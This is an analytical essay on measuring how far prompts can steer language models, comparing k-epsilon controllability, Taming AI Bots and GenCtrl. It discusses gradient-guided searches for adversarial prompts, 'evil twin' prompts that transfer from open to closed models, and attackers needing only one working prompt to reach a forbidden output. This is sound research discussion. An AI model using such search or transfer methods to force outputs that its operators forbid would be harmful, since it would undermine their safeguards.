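For the random targets, at 6% per token, the line would reach an epsilon of 0.03 at about 56 tokens. This is a guess, because the experiment used no prompts longer than 10 tokens, and the other 46 tokens might help much more or much less than the first 10 did.

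The search method also changes with prompt length, from greedy back-generation for prompts of up to three tokens to greedy coordinate gradient for prompts of four or more. The line therefore reflects how well each method searches as well as how the models behave. A longer prompt gives a search more options, but a search with a fixed number of steps covers a smaller fraction of them.

Measuring would be better than extrapolating, and only the 142 unsolved Falcon-7b pairs would need another round. At k = 20 and two minutes per pair, that would take about five hours on one processor. About 7 failures should remain if the steady fall continues and about 53 under the alternative, so even this small test could distinguish the two possibilities.

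### Why a failed search proves nothing

A failed search doesn't show that no working prompt exists, because it tries only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues' gradient-guided search was set to run 34 rounds with 768 alternative prompts each, or about 26,000 prompts per attempt. Falcon has about 10^19 possible four-token prompts and 10^48 ten-token prompts.

When the search fails on a pair, the pair may be unreachable, or the search may have missed a prompt that works. The measured epsilon counts both kinds of failure, so it can be too high for the tested pairs but not too low, apart from successes that depend on rounding. Bhargava and colleagues therefore call their values upper-bound estimates.

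Falcon-7b's confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.033 covers only sampling error. Better searching can only lower the value, so the upper end is still a rough upper limit on the true epsilon, but the lower end is not a lower limit. With a perfect search, the value might be 0.02, 0.005 or even zero. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Falcon-7b is k-epsilon controllable on Wikitext with k = 10 and epsilon = 0.035, but it can't refute the claim that the model also meets epsilon = 0.01.

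The error may differ between models and between datasets. If prompts were easier to find for Llama-7b than for Falcon-7b, Llama-7b's measured epsilon would be lower even if the true values were equal. Some of the 330 random targets that Falcon-7b didn't produce may be reachable, so their share of more than half is also an upper estimate.

The result of a suffix search can depend on its starting point. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used a variant of the gradient-guided search to adjust a suffix until a model answered in German. The search was run twice on the same 30 prompts, starting once from a row of x's and once from "Please answer in German". On Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded on 29 prompts from the x's and 27 from the instruction, so the run from the instruction missed a working suffix for at least two prompts. On Qwen3-4B the counts were 29 and 28, and on the other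 two models they were equal.

The researchers concluded that the starting text makes essentially no difference. That is fair for the overall success rates, since a difference of two prompts out of 30 could be chance, but for epsilon each missed pair counts as a failure. The German experiment tested for a behaviour rather than an exact target token, so it can't show how many pairs Bhargava and colleagues missed.

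The obvious countermeasure is to search again from a different starting point. *Distribution Prompting* (2025) did this routinely when testing whether a prompt of five numerical vectors can make a model produce a whole desired distribution over the next token, which Bhargava and colleagues had listed as an open problem. The random starting point was varied to keep chance in the starting vectors from distorting the results. Each search ran for at most 500 passes and stopped early after 20 without improvement.

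Repeated searches can also be used to estimate roughly how many solvable pairs they all missed. The method is the one ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose that, among 200 hard pairs, one search solves 150, an independent search solves 140, and 120 pairs are solved by both. The estimated number of solvable pairs is 150 × 140 / 120 = 175. The two searches together solved 170, so they missed about five, and epsilon should count about 25 failures instead of 30.

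This calculation assumes that every solvable pair is equally easy to solve. But both searches will tend to solve the easy pairs and miss the hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of solvable pairs too low. So even the corrected epsilon would probably be too high.

Two runs of the same algorithm may miss the same prompts, so it helps to use a different kind of search on the remaining failures. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains a second language model, the investigator, to write a prompt for a given target, so the search doesn't start from scratch for each one. In this task, called string elicitation, success means that the output matches the target string exactly. This is reachability with an empty imposed text and no fixed budget. The training also rewards fluent prompts, so they should be easier to type than those from a token-swapping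 search.

An investigator could take an imposed text as an additional input and search for prompts of at most k tokens. It would probably do better than a direct search on pairs where a sensible instruction works, and worse on pairs that need a strange prompt. A pair counts as solved if either method finds a prompt, so adding a method can lower the measured epsilon but never raise it.

A failed search does not prove that no working prompt exists unless the search was exhaustive. Anyone who publishes an epsilon should therefore also report the search method, the number of steps and the number of restarts. Two measured values are comparable only if the searches were about equally thorough.

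### Newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a k-epsilon value for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the 2023 results for Falcon and Llama are still the main published evidence. It is not known whether current models would have a lower epsilon on the same strings. They predict text better, which raises the share of pairs solved at k = 0, but better prediction doesn't make the remaining pairs easier to steer.

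Some recent work uses similar names for different quantities. *GenCtrl* tested then-current language models and image generators and found that they were seldom controllable on simple tasks. This does not contradict the 97% for Falcon-7b, because the toolkit starts from the textbook definition of controllability, which allows no unreachable values.

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 25 models a "controllability score" between 0.059 and 0.538. It measures how far a model changes its own internal activity when a prompt instructs it to, so it has no budget k and no target text. The score didn't rise with model size, and within most model families the newer models scored lower. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the smaller and weaker models tested, had the highest score. These scores can't be converted into an epsilon, but they are a reason not to assume that newer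 or larger models are easier to steer in every sense.

Repeating the 2023 experiment on a newer open model of 7 billion parameters would be affordable. If epsilon fell by about 26% per token, as it did for Falcon-7b, the published search times imply roughly 200 to 530 hours on one A100 for 5,000 pairs. However, the gradient-guided search needs the model's weights, and many of the most capable models are available only as a service. Testing those would require search methods that use only the model's outputs, and a weaker search would raise the measured epsilon.

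## Two other definitions of controllability

*GenCtrl* relaxes the textbook definition of controllability in a different way from k-epsilon controllability, which helps explain why its results look so much worse than the 97% for Falcon-7b. *Taming AI Bots* (May 2023) gives an earlier definition and concludes from it that a skilled user can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning.

### Control over meanings

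In early 2023, the operator of a popular chatbot limited access to it after users got it to write sentences that readers found spooky or outrageous. Soatto, Tabuada, Chaudhari and Liu asked which states a user can bring a chatbot into, and whether its designer can prevent this.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^4,000 possible sequences, almost all of them nonsense. Soatto and colleagues therefore consider only "meaningful" sentences, which they define as all the sentence fragments on the Internet and everything one can build by joining, completing and cutting them. A meaningful sentence needn't be true or sensible, but a person could have posted it online.

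The definition doesn't specify how long a fragment must be. Soatto and colleagues exclude single tokens, since joining those would produce every possible sequence. But two-word fragments aren't much better, because "purple of" and "the seven" probably both occur somewhere online, and a long chain of such pairs is still nonsense.

A meaning is a class of sentences that some classifier, φ, treats as equivalent. "The train leaves at noon" and "Departure: 12:00" could have the same meaning despite sharing no words. The classifier has to come from human judgements, and Soatto and colleagues admit that it is only as reliable as those judgements are consistent. The same group uses the idea again in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2025).

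Soatto and colleagues use a minimum probability θ in the same way as tau. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some opening leads the model to write that sentence with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps.

In the first version, the opening is a single token. No model can meet this definition if it is read literally. After any opening, at most one sentence can have a probability above 1/2, so a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows at most 10,000 such sentences.

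The requirement is easier to meet if the target is a meaning, because any sentence in the class will do. Two suitable openings are enough if φ only separates toxic sentences from harmless ones, but if φ makes fine distinctions, there may again be more meanings than openings. So whether a model is controllable in this sense depends partly on the classifier. Soatto and colleagues then allow longer openings, and later whole conversations.

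### What the conclusion rests on

In a conversation, the last ℓ tokens of the context are controllable if the user can turn them into any chosen sequence, whatever the starting context. The user and the model take turns writing one token each, so the user types half of that sequence. To end with "at noon", the user only has to get the model to write "at" and can then type "noon". Bhargava and colleagues would disregard this solution as partly trivial.

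Soatto and colleagues prove two theorems about this property. The first gives a necessary condition for the last ℓ tokens to be controllable. When the last ℓ − 2 tokens are fixed, every token in the vocabulary must be the model's next token for some choice of the text before them.

This is prefix control with a one-token target and a budget equal to the rest of the context window. Bhargava and colleagues in effect tested the same condition with a budget of only ten control tokens when they tried random target tokens on Falcon-7b. Their search failed for 54% of the targets, but because the budget was so much smaller, these failures don't refute the condition.

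The second theorem gives a sufficient condition, which is much more demanding. When one token about ℓ places from the end is replaced by each token in the vocabulary in turn, and all the others stay fixed, the model's next token must take every possible value exactly once. This must hold for every choice of the other tokens.

The three-token model from the worked example meets this condition for one of its imposed texts. Before the text "b", the prompts a, b and c lead to the greedy outputs b, a and c, so each token appears once. Before the text "a", they lead to a, b and a, so c never appears and the condition fails. A real model would surely fail it too, since putting "So" or "Well" before "the capital of France is" presumably gives "Paris" both times.

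Soatto and colleagues therefore need an assumption, which they call Postulate 1. It has two parts:

- As a map from whole texts to whole texts, a well-trained model can produce every text, and several texts may lead to the same one.
- As a map from meanings to meanings, it is effectively one-to-one, so for each meaning a user can find the one that leads to it.

The first part can't hold for arbitrary texts under greedy decoding. There are finitely many texts of a given length, and a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every member can't map two members to the same one. The postulate has to refer to random sampling, where every text has some probability of appearing.

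The second part comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires every meaning to have an input that leads to it. It also doesn't imply the condition in the second theorem, because a one-to-one map between whole texts or meanings needn't be one-to-one in a single token. Soatto and colleagues call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments too large to run in 2023.

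Their experiments test whether a language model can judge complete sentences. On a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness, LLaMA-7B chose correctly 51.6% of the time, while giving the same answer every time would have scored 51.7%. A version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback scored 75.0% on a sample about helpfulness, almost as high as the 75.5% of a model built for the task. These results support the claim that a model needs human supervision to judge meaning, but they don't show which meanings a user can reach.

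The paper's practical advice depends less on the postulate. Soatto and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's designer add their own control input at each turn, such as a reminder to be polite, before the conversation becomes toxic. They also argue that a model should see toxic text in training, because otherwise it will be worse at recognising such text and an attacker will need the same number of turns as before, or perhaps fewer.

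### Leaving out nonsense

Bhargava and colleagues object that the restriction to meaningful sentences makes the theory hard to use in practice. They quote a remark in *Taming AI Bots* that a bot "fed gibberish" operates outside the conditions of its training, so one can't predict its reachable set. Their own definition therefore allows nonsense in both the state and the input.

They are right about the inputs, because users paste in error logs and damaged files, and attackers type any text that serves their purpose. Soatto and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker allowed to enter arbitrary text could in theory extract the model's weights, and they recommend safeguards on both input and output.

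The case for restricting the outputs is stronger. Few users need a model to write a random string, so being unable to write one doesn't make a model hard to steer in any way that matters to them. Bhargava and colleagues also restrict the outputs in practice, since most of their targets are plausible next tokens.

Using meanings as targets would also avoid a weakness of exact tokens. If the target is "noon" and the model writes "12 o'clock", the pair fails under k-epsilon controllability, though most readers would accept the answer. However, someone has to supply φ, and two people with different classifiers will get different results from the same model.

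### Outcomes, prompts and starting texts in GenCtrl

Emily Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released *GenCtrl* in January 2026 and published it at ICLR 2026. They say earlier theories of this kind, including that of Soatto and colleagues, "often rely on impractical assumptions". Their approach treats the model as a black box and needs only its replies.

The person measuring controllability makes three choices:

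1. **An attribute of the reply,** such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. If the attribute is continuous, one divides its range into N bins and accepts an error margin γ. Each bin, or each value of a discrete attribute, is an outcome.
2. **A distribution of inputs.** For example, the input might be "Write a string of n characters", with n drawn at random from 1 to 10.
3. **A distribution of starting texts,** which correspond to the imposed text x0.

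An outcome counts as reached from a starting text if a randomly drawn input produces it with probability at least p. Under greedy decoding, each input has one reply, so this probability depends only on which input is drawn. Tau instead concerns the model's choice of tokens after one fixed prompt. If the model also samples its reply at random, the probability depends on both the input drawn and the tokens sampled.

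Suppose we draw one prompt from a collection of 100, each equally likely, and only one of them makes the model write seven characters. That outcome has a probability of 0.01, so with p = 0.05 it doesn't count as reached, even though the collection contains a prompt that produces it.

Finally, an outcome is α-controllable if at least a fraction 1 − α of the starting texts can reach it. *GenCtrl* gives an example with four starting texts and the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8. If three of the texts can reach each length, not necessarily the same three each time, then all four lengths are α-controllable with α = 0.25.

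### How many inputs to try

To find out which outcomes a starting text reaches, one draws m inputs and records the results. If an outcome has a probability of at least p, the chance that all m samples miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N outcomes, the chance of missing at least one of those that count is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and m must also be at least N. With 2 outcomes, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is log(0.025) / log(0.99) = 367.04, so one needs 368 samples.

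Both logarithms must have the same base. An example in the paper's appendix, with 8 outcomes, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, gives 2,204 samples, but the formula gives 5,073. The smaller number comes from using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator. With 2,204 samples, the upper limit on the chance of missing an outcome is 0.88 instead of the intended 0.05.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on formality requests to Gemma3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They used 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution and ran the procedure 200 times. The theorem required 104 samples, though about 40 would have met the guarantee.

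If an outcome doesn't appear among the samples, its probability is probably below p, but it may still be reachable. For example, an outcome with a probability of 0.001 has a 69% chance of not appearing in 368 samples, even though some inputs produce it.

### How many starting texts to try

One repeats this for k starting texts and keeps only the outcomes that every one of them reached. If fewer than a share 1 − α of all starting texts can reach an outcome, the chance that it survives all k rounds is less than (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues want the amount of wrongly kept outcomes to stay below ε, with a chance of at most δ_C that it doesn't, and derive

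k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, this is log(0.0025) / log(0.9) = 56.87, so one needs 57 starting texts.

Together, the two formulas give a guarantee that holds with a probability of at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, where δ_R is the δ of the first formula. If δ_C and δ_R are both 0.05 and k is 57, this comes to about 5%, which is too low to be useful. To get 95%, δ_R has to be much smaller. One choice that works for 2 outcomes and p = 0.01 is 64 starting texts with about 850 inputs each, or roughly 54,000 conversations. The toolkit looks for the split that needs the fewest conversations.

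The procedure is also stricter than the definition. An outcome that 92% of starting texts reach is α-controllable at α = 0.1, but it survives 57 rounds with probability 0.92^57, or about 0.9%. An outcome has an even chance of surviving only if almost 99% of starting texts reach it. Cheng and colleagues state in a footnote that their estimate never leaves out an outcome that belongs in the set, but this holds only for outcomes that every starting text reaches.

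In the paper's own example, the procedure would probably return no lengths, while the definition gives all four. With α = 0.25, the formula requires 21 starting texts, drawn at random from the four. For each length, there is one text from which it cannot be reached, and that text will almost certainly be among the 21.

Calculating the share of sampled starting texts that reached each outcome, with a confidence interval, would be better than intersecting. This takes no further runs of the model because the toolkit returns every sampled conversation.

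### The formality experiment

In the main experiment with language models, the prompt requests a story with a formality drawn at random between 0 and 1. A neural network scores the reply. If the score doesn't match the request, the next message gives the requested and measured formality and asks the model to try again, for up to five turns. The starting texts are conversation openings written by another model, Mistral 7B.

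One version of the prompt contains only the request, and the other adds five example texts whose formality is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Decoding is greedy, and the parameters are α = 0.1, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. If a model always followed the request exactly, its output would fall in each of ten bins with a probability of 0.1, twice what p requires.

| Model | Whole range controllable after five turns, no examples | Whole range controllable after five turns, five examples |
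|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | no | no |
| Qwen3-4B | no | yes |
| Gemma3-4B | no | yes |

Without examples, the controllable range grew from turn to turn, but all three models tended to write too formally. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, one turn with examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without them, while the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B.

A model that covers the whole range of formality can still produce the wrong level for each request. Cheng and colleagues separately measure how closely the output matches the request, and call this calibration. With examples, Qwen3-4B's typical error was 0.09. Without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 0.25 on average, while choosing the formality at random would give an error of 0.33.

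Results on other tasks varied. With five examples, Gemma3-4B could produce 80% of the string lengths from 1 to 10. When the task was to write a sentence with a given average word length, the controllable share of the range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which had done very well on formality. Qwen3-4B often wrote stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Larger Qwen models were controllable over more of the range than smaller ones on the tasks where Cheng and colleagues compared model sizes.

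### Why one paper finds control and the other finds fragility

Much of the gap comes from how each paper chooses prompts. Bhargava and colleagues search for the best prompt for each pair and need only one success. Cheng and colleagues draw prompts from a fixed set of templates and measure the typical result. They checked by hand that the formality values they requested are reachable with some input, so their failures mean that ordinary requests often don't work. A prompt such as "Repeat this sentence", followed by a very informal sentence, would probably make all three models produce text with a low formality score, but it isn't one of the templates.

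The targets also differ. The published k-epsilon controllability experiments target one exact token, which the prompt may contain. An attribute target is easier to hit in one respect, because many different texts have a formality of about 0.5. But the model has to judge its own text while writing it, by counting letters or estimating formality, and producing a given token doesn't require that skill.

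The last difference is that k-epsilon controllability averages over pairs of starting text and target, while the other definition requires every outcome to be reachable. Suppose a dataset has 100 equally likely targets, each paired with random starting texts, and both definitions use the same rule for what counts as reached. If three targets can't be reached from any starting text and the rest always can, epsilon is only 0.03, but the model fails the other definition.

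Epsilon would also be 0.03 if each of the 100 targets could not be reached from a different 3% of the texts. Every target could then be reached from 97% of the texts, so all 100 would be α-controllable at α = 0.1.

| Which pairs fail | ε | α-controllable targets (α = 0.1) | Targets expected to survive 57 rounds of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 targets, from every text | 0.03 | 97 | 97 |
| Every target, from 3% of texts | 0.03 | 100 | about 18 |

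The last column follows from 0.97^57, which is about 0.18, and assumes that sampling inputs finds every outcome that counts. In the second case, a model that fails on only 3% of pairs would look very uncontrollable, because the procedure drops a target after a single failure.

Epsilon does put some limit on the number of neglected targets, because it is the average, over all targets, of the share of texts from which each target fails. If epsilon is 0.03, for example, at most 29 of the 100 targets can fail from more than 10% of the texts. Conversely, if every target is α-controllable, epsilon can't exceed α.

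These links don't hold for the Wikitext results, because each target comes with its own text. The 2023 data contain few repeated targets, so we can't tell from them whether Falcon-7b's 142 failures are spread over many tokens or concentrated on a few that are hard to reach from any text. One could find out by pairing a fixed list of targets with every text in a sample and reporting the failure rate for each target along with the average.

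A model can have high average accuracy and still fail the controllability test. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B for an even or an odd number. It usually gave the right kind, but from some starting texts it didn't reach both outcomes often enough to pass.

### The same letters with different meanings

In their February 2026 survey, Nosrati and colleagues keep the 2024 wording of k-epsilon controllability and discuss prompting alongside two other ways of steering a model, editing its weights and adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs. They note that there is no formal theory of reachability for adding a vector. A token budget can't be applied to this method because the vector has no length in tokens. The definitions in *GenCtrl* would still apply because they allow any kind of input, although the paper's experiments use prompts.

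These papers use symbols differently. A dash means that the paper does not use the symbol in its account of controllability.

| Symbol | Bhargava and colleagues | *Taming AI Bots* | *GenCtrl* |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | Greatest number of tokens in the prompt | Counter for pairs of turns, one by the user and one by the model | Number of starting texts sampled |
| ε | Tolerated share of pairs with no working prompt | How far a detector's score for toxic text falls short of 1 | Tolerated amount of wrongly included outcomes |
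| α | – | – | Share of starting texts that may fail to reach an outcome |
| p | – | – | Lowest probability, over random inputs, at which an outcome counts |
| δ | – | – | Accepted chance that the sampling guarantee fails |
| θ | – | Lowest probability at which a sentence counts as reached | – |

In the 2023 paper, "k = 10 and ε = 0.05" describes a fairly steerable model, one for which ten tokens are enough for 95% of pairs. In *GenCtrl*, the same values describe a small experiment with ten starting texts. With δ_C = 0.05, ten texts support a claim only for an α of about 0.45 or more, which allows almost half of all starting texts to fail.

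## Judging what a low epsilon shows

Suppose a supplier tells you that a model is (10, 0.03)-controllable on a named dataset, meaning that at least 97% of the pairs have a working prompt of ten or fewer tokens. Even if this is true, there are five things to check before relying on it.

### What the prompt may depend on

In the three-token model, one control token is enough for five of the six pairs under the greedy criterion. But every prompt gives a different output from the text "a" than from the text "b". The prompt b, for example, makes the model write b after "a" and a after "b". No single prompt reaches the same target from both texts, so epsilon depends heavily on how often one may change the prompt:

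| The prompt may depend on | Failures at k = 1 |
|---|---|
| the text and the target | 1 of 6 |
| the target only | 3 of 6 |
| neither | 4 of 6 |

With one prompt per target, each target fails from one of the two texts. If one prompt must serve all six pairs, it solves two of them, no better than using no prompt. On any dataset, the failure rate never falls from one row to the next, because each row gives the person steering less freedom.

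The published definition belongs in the top row. In the experiments that paired each text with its 75 most likely next tokens, a fixed prompt has only one greedy output per text, so it must fail on at least 74 of the 75 targets, or 98.7%. Falcon-7b's epsilon of 0.106 comes from the same pairs, with a new prompt for each pair.

*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* is motivated by the case of a designer who controls only the system prompt. If that designer wants every reply to begin with a particular word, the middle row applies, and nobody has reported it for Falcon or Llama. An existing method comes close to measuring it. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) search for the single prompt that makes 100 given documents jointly most likely. One could replace the documents with 100 imposed texts that share a target, then count the failures on texts not used in the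 search.

The search also uses the target, so nobody could get 97% accuracy by prompting the model on passages whose ending they don't know.

There is still a good argument for the published order. It gives the person steering every advantage, so a pair that truly has no working prompt fails for every system prompt and every user on the same budget. The epsilon in the lower rows therefore can't be smaller than the true epsilon, which also limits how well software can do by writing a fresh prompt for each input. A measured epsilon of 0.03 isn't a lower bound, because the search may have missed working prompts. Bhargava and colleagues had such prompt-writing software, or "LLM controllers", in mind, and they mention preliminary experiments in which language models got better with training at controlling other models.

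### Whether anyone could find the prompt

A pair counts as solved if at least one of the roughly 10^45 ten-token prompts in Llama's vocabulary works, no matter how many others do.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies the probability that a randomly drawn input makes a given token the greedy output. k-epsilon controllability leaves this probability out, so it counts a target with probability 10^−10 and one with probability 10^−20 as equally reachable. Sampling can't tell them apart either, because a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no success if the probability is far below 1/n.

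Two models can have the same epsilon even if working prompts are much harder to find on one than on the other. For a typical target, one random prompt in 1,000 might work on model A and one in 10^20 on model B. Someone who tries 1,000 random prompts would then have a 63% chance of success on A and practically none on B.

The prompts that searches find don't look like anything a person would type. In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that make the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model write a given continuation word for word. One of their prompts has "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among stray symbols and ends in "they". The model continues with "attack the body's own tissues."

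The prompt is odd but not completely opaque. To test how much of it a reader can make out, the researchers marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. However, the researchers could see the continuation while marking, and recognising a keyword in an existing prompt is much easier than inventing the prompt.

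Other tests suggest that working prompts often have close variants that also work. The researchers tried the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each position, and on average 303 of them left the continuation intact, though half the positions allowed 15 or fewer. They could also shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens, without changing the output. Yet searches that started with fewer than ten tokens usually failed. The search apparently needs more tokens than the finished prompt does, which is one more reason to think that measured epsilons at small k are too high.

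The last token of a prompt could almost never be removed, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. In the Wikitext experiments, the imposed text comes at the end of the prompt, so these findings probably apply better to suffix control than to prefix control.

The searches need the model's weights, which most users of a commercial model don't have. Two results from Melamed and colleagues bear on how much this protects a model:

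- **A readable guess is a good start.** They showed GPT-4 100 documents that Vicuna-7b, an open model, had written from one prompt, and had it guess the prompt. A gradient-guided search that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original prompt's behaviour than the guess itself for 92% of 100 prompts. A search that started from arbitrary tokens did so for only 54%.
- **The results carry over to other models.** They ran the 100 optimised prompts on other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompt. The share with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, against 71% for Vicuna-7B.

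So someone could search for a prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one. But these ratings measure whether a reply is on topic, and control over an exact target token may transfer less often.

Penalizing unnatural text made the match worse for about 70% of the prompts. Allowing only common English tokens did not hurt the match, and improved it in a slight majority of comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an epsilon for prompts that people can type.

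The definition could also limit the effort spent finding a prompt instead of the prompt's length. *Taming AI Bots* mentions a prompt engineer's working day as a possible time limit. This would be closer to practice, but the result would change with the engineer and as search tools improved. Whether a prompt exists depends only on the model, the pair and k. Existence is also the right question for a forbidden output, because an attacker needs only one prompt and can share it once found.

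### Exact words and meaning

Suppose an imposed text ends with "Is the museum open on Mondays? Answer:" and the target is "Yes". If a prompt makes the model write "Yes, every day except Monday", the pair counts as reached, because the target is only one token long. If the best prompt yields "It is open", the pair counts as a failure.

For the same pairs and budget, an evaluator can compare the failure rates for producing an answer's first token, its exact sentence, and its meaning (any sentence that a fair reader would accept). A prompt that produces the exact sentence also produces its first token and its meaning, so the failure rate for exact sentences is at least as high as the other two. The museum example shows that a prompt can get the first token right and the meaning wrong, or the reverse.

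An epsilon of 0.03 for first tokens is therefore compatible with any epsilon from 0.03 to 1 for whole sentences. Values near 1 do occur, since the counting limit means that ten-token Llama prompts can reach almost none of the possible random 12-token strings.

The outlook is better for ordinary sentences. The continuations that Rakotonirina and colleagues elicited averaged 8.4 tokens, and one was a full sentence about a film that is a mess but worth seeing. But Pythia had already generated every target after a Wikipedia passage, so each was known to be reachable with a prompt of about 39 tokens. The researchers also discarded the continuations for which the search failed, and kept the set small because searching is slow. We therefore can't calculate an epsilon from their 208 successes. Nosrati and colleagues list limited control over several tokens among the weaknesses of prompting.

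In the same experiments, swapping one token of a working prompt often produced a continuation that closely resembled the old one, with a few words changed to reflect the new token. An exact criterion would count each of these continuations as a failure, although some readers would accept them.

Probably the best argument for requiring exact tokens is that matching by meaning needs a judge, and a search over many prompts will find the judge's mistakes. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly accepts one unrelated reply in 1,000. The gradient-guided search of Bhargava and colleagues tries about 26,000 prompts per attempt, so the judge would wrongly accept about 26 replies, and almost every pair would count as solved. Exact matching avoids these errors and doesn't require deciding which texts are sensible. Measuring an attribute such as length, as *GenCtrl* does, avoids part of the problem, but only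 for properties that a program can score reliably.

### When the model gives its answer

In the published experiments, the model's output is the single token it writes directly after the imposed text. Many models from 2025 and 2026 instead write long reasoning before they answer.

The formalism has room for this, because the output can be read at any later step T that satisfies

T > |u| + |x0| + r

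Here |u| is the number of control tokens and |x0| is the number of imposed tokens. In the longest Wikitext case, the immediate readout is at step 42. If the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the readout would be at step 2,042.

An epsilon for step 42 may not hold for step 2,042, as the three-token model shows. Suppose the model reads only the last two tokens, so that its table also determines every later token. The text is "a", and at most one control token is allowed. The first token written can be either a or b, and getting b requires the prompt b. With that prompt, the model writes b, b, a, b and so on. With any other prompt, or none, it writes a every time. The third token is therefore a whatever the prompt, so b is unreachable at that step, but it is reachable again at the fourth.

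A reasoning model also determines when its reasoning ends, so T differs from prompt to prompt. Applying the definition therefore requires a rule for choosing T, for instance that the output is whatever follows the marker that ends the reasoning. If any T were allowed, a model that wrote "Could it be noon? No, the timetable rules that out" would have reached the target "noon". A model that mentions every option before rejecting most of them would then look almost perfectly controllable.

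The effect of long reasoning on epsilon is hard to predict. It might help a model follow an awkward instruction, or lead it back to the answer it would have given anyway. If every token attracted equal attention, the ten control tokens' share would fall from 24% to about 0.5% after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. This overstates their loss of influence, because the prompt also shapes the reasoning.

The main obstacle to measuring controllability with reasoning is probably the amount of computation. In the published experiments, the search runs the model once to test each candidate prompt. With reasoning, the model would have to generate 2,000 tokens before each answer, so an attempt with 26,000 candidates would take about 52 million tokens. The gradient would also help less, because the reasoning changes abruptly whenever a token does.

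In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues listed the control of chain-of-thought as an open problem, along with its stability (whether the output settles down as the text gets longer). Nosrati and colleagues still listed chain-of-thought control as open in February 2026. A buyer of a reasoning model should therefore ask at which step the supplier measured epsilon, and should not assume that a value from the first token applies to later ones.

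That limited statement is still useful. With an immediate readout, the model writes nothing between the prompt and the target, so a failure can't be due to a mistake in its written reasoning. The test also takes little enough compute to repeat on thousands of pairs, and every longer output has to begin with a first token.

### One token or the whole distribution

A low epsilon might show that one prompt makes "heads" a model's most likely output and another makes "tails" the most likely. It doesn't show whether any prompt makes the two equally likely, which a program would need if it sampled the model's output to simulate a fair coin flip.

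Bhargava and colleagues call this harder task distributional control. They ask whether a prompt can bring the model's next-token distribution P close to a chosen distribution P*, with

D_KL(P ‖ P*) ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/P*) over tokens drawn from P. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. Epsilon here is the largest divergence one accepts, not a share of pairs, so a supplier who quotes "epsilon = 0.03" for distributional control is making a different claim from one who quotes it for k-epsilon controllability.

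The order of the two distributions matters. A fair coin gives zero probability to every token except two, while softmax gives every token a positive probability. The divergence as written above is then infinite for every prompt. In the opposite order, D_KL(P* ‖ P), which Melamed and colleagues use, it is finite. For a coin between a and b in the three-token model, starting from the text "a", it comes to:

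| Control prompt | P(a) | P(b) | D_KL(P* ‖ P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.164 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.112 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.290 |
| c | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.003 |

Both a and b are reachable with a one-token prompt, but the available prompt that comes closest to an even split between them produces a more often than b, and produces neither a tenth of the time.

*Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* poses the question in a stronger form, whether a prompt can force the divergence from an arbitrary distribution to zero. For real models the answer is no, because of the same narrow last layer that can make some tokens unable to come out on top. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is

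log(P_i / P_j) = (w_i − w_j) · x + b_i − b_j

where x is the feature vector of d numbers. A distribution over |V| tokens has |V| − 1 such ratios to choose freely, but x can set at most d of them independently. For the translation models mentioned earlier, with about 30,000 tokens and a d of about 1,024, that is 1,024 out of 29,999. For almost every P*, there is then a smallest divergence that no prompt can beat, however long it is. Putting a single token on top is far less demanding.

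How close prompts come in practice depends on the target distribution. Melamed and colleagues compared distributions over whole replies from Vicuna-7b. For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4's readable guess at the prompt gave a divergence of 16.3 from the original, and an optimised string ending in "of stars efect" gave 4.4. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical reply to the original prompt (in the geometric mean) is about 80 times less probable after the optimised one. These targets were easy in one respect, because the original prompt produces each of them exactly, whereas there may be no prompt that produces an arbitrary P* exactly.

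None of this matters for software that decodes greedily, because only the top token has any effect. The greedy criterion also gives a yes or no for each pair, so researchers can average over thousands of pairs and compare the result between models with the same tokenizer. A distributional version would need both a cutoff for the divergence and a tolerated share of failures, and both are already called epsilon.
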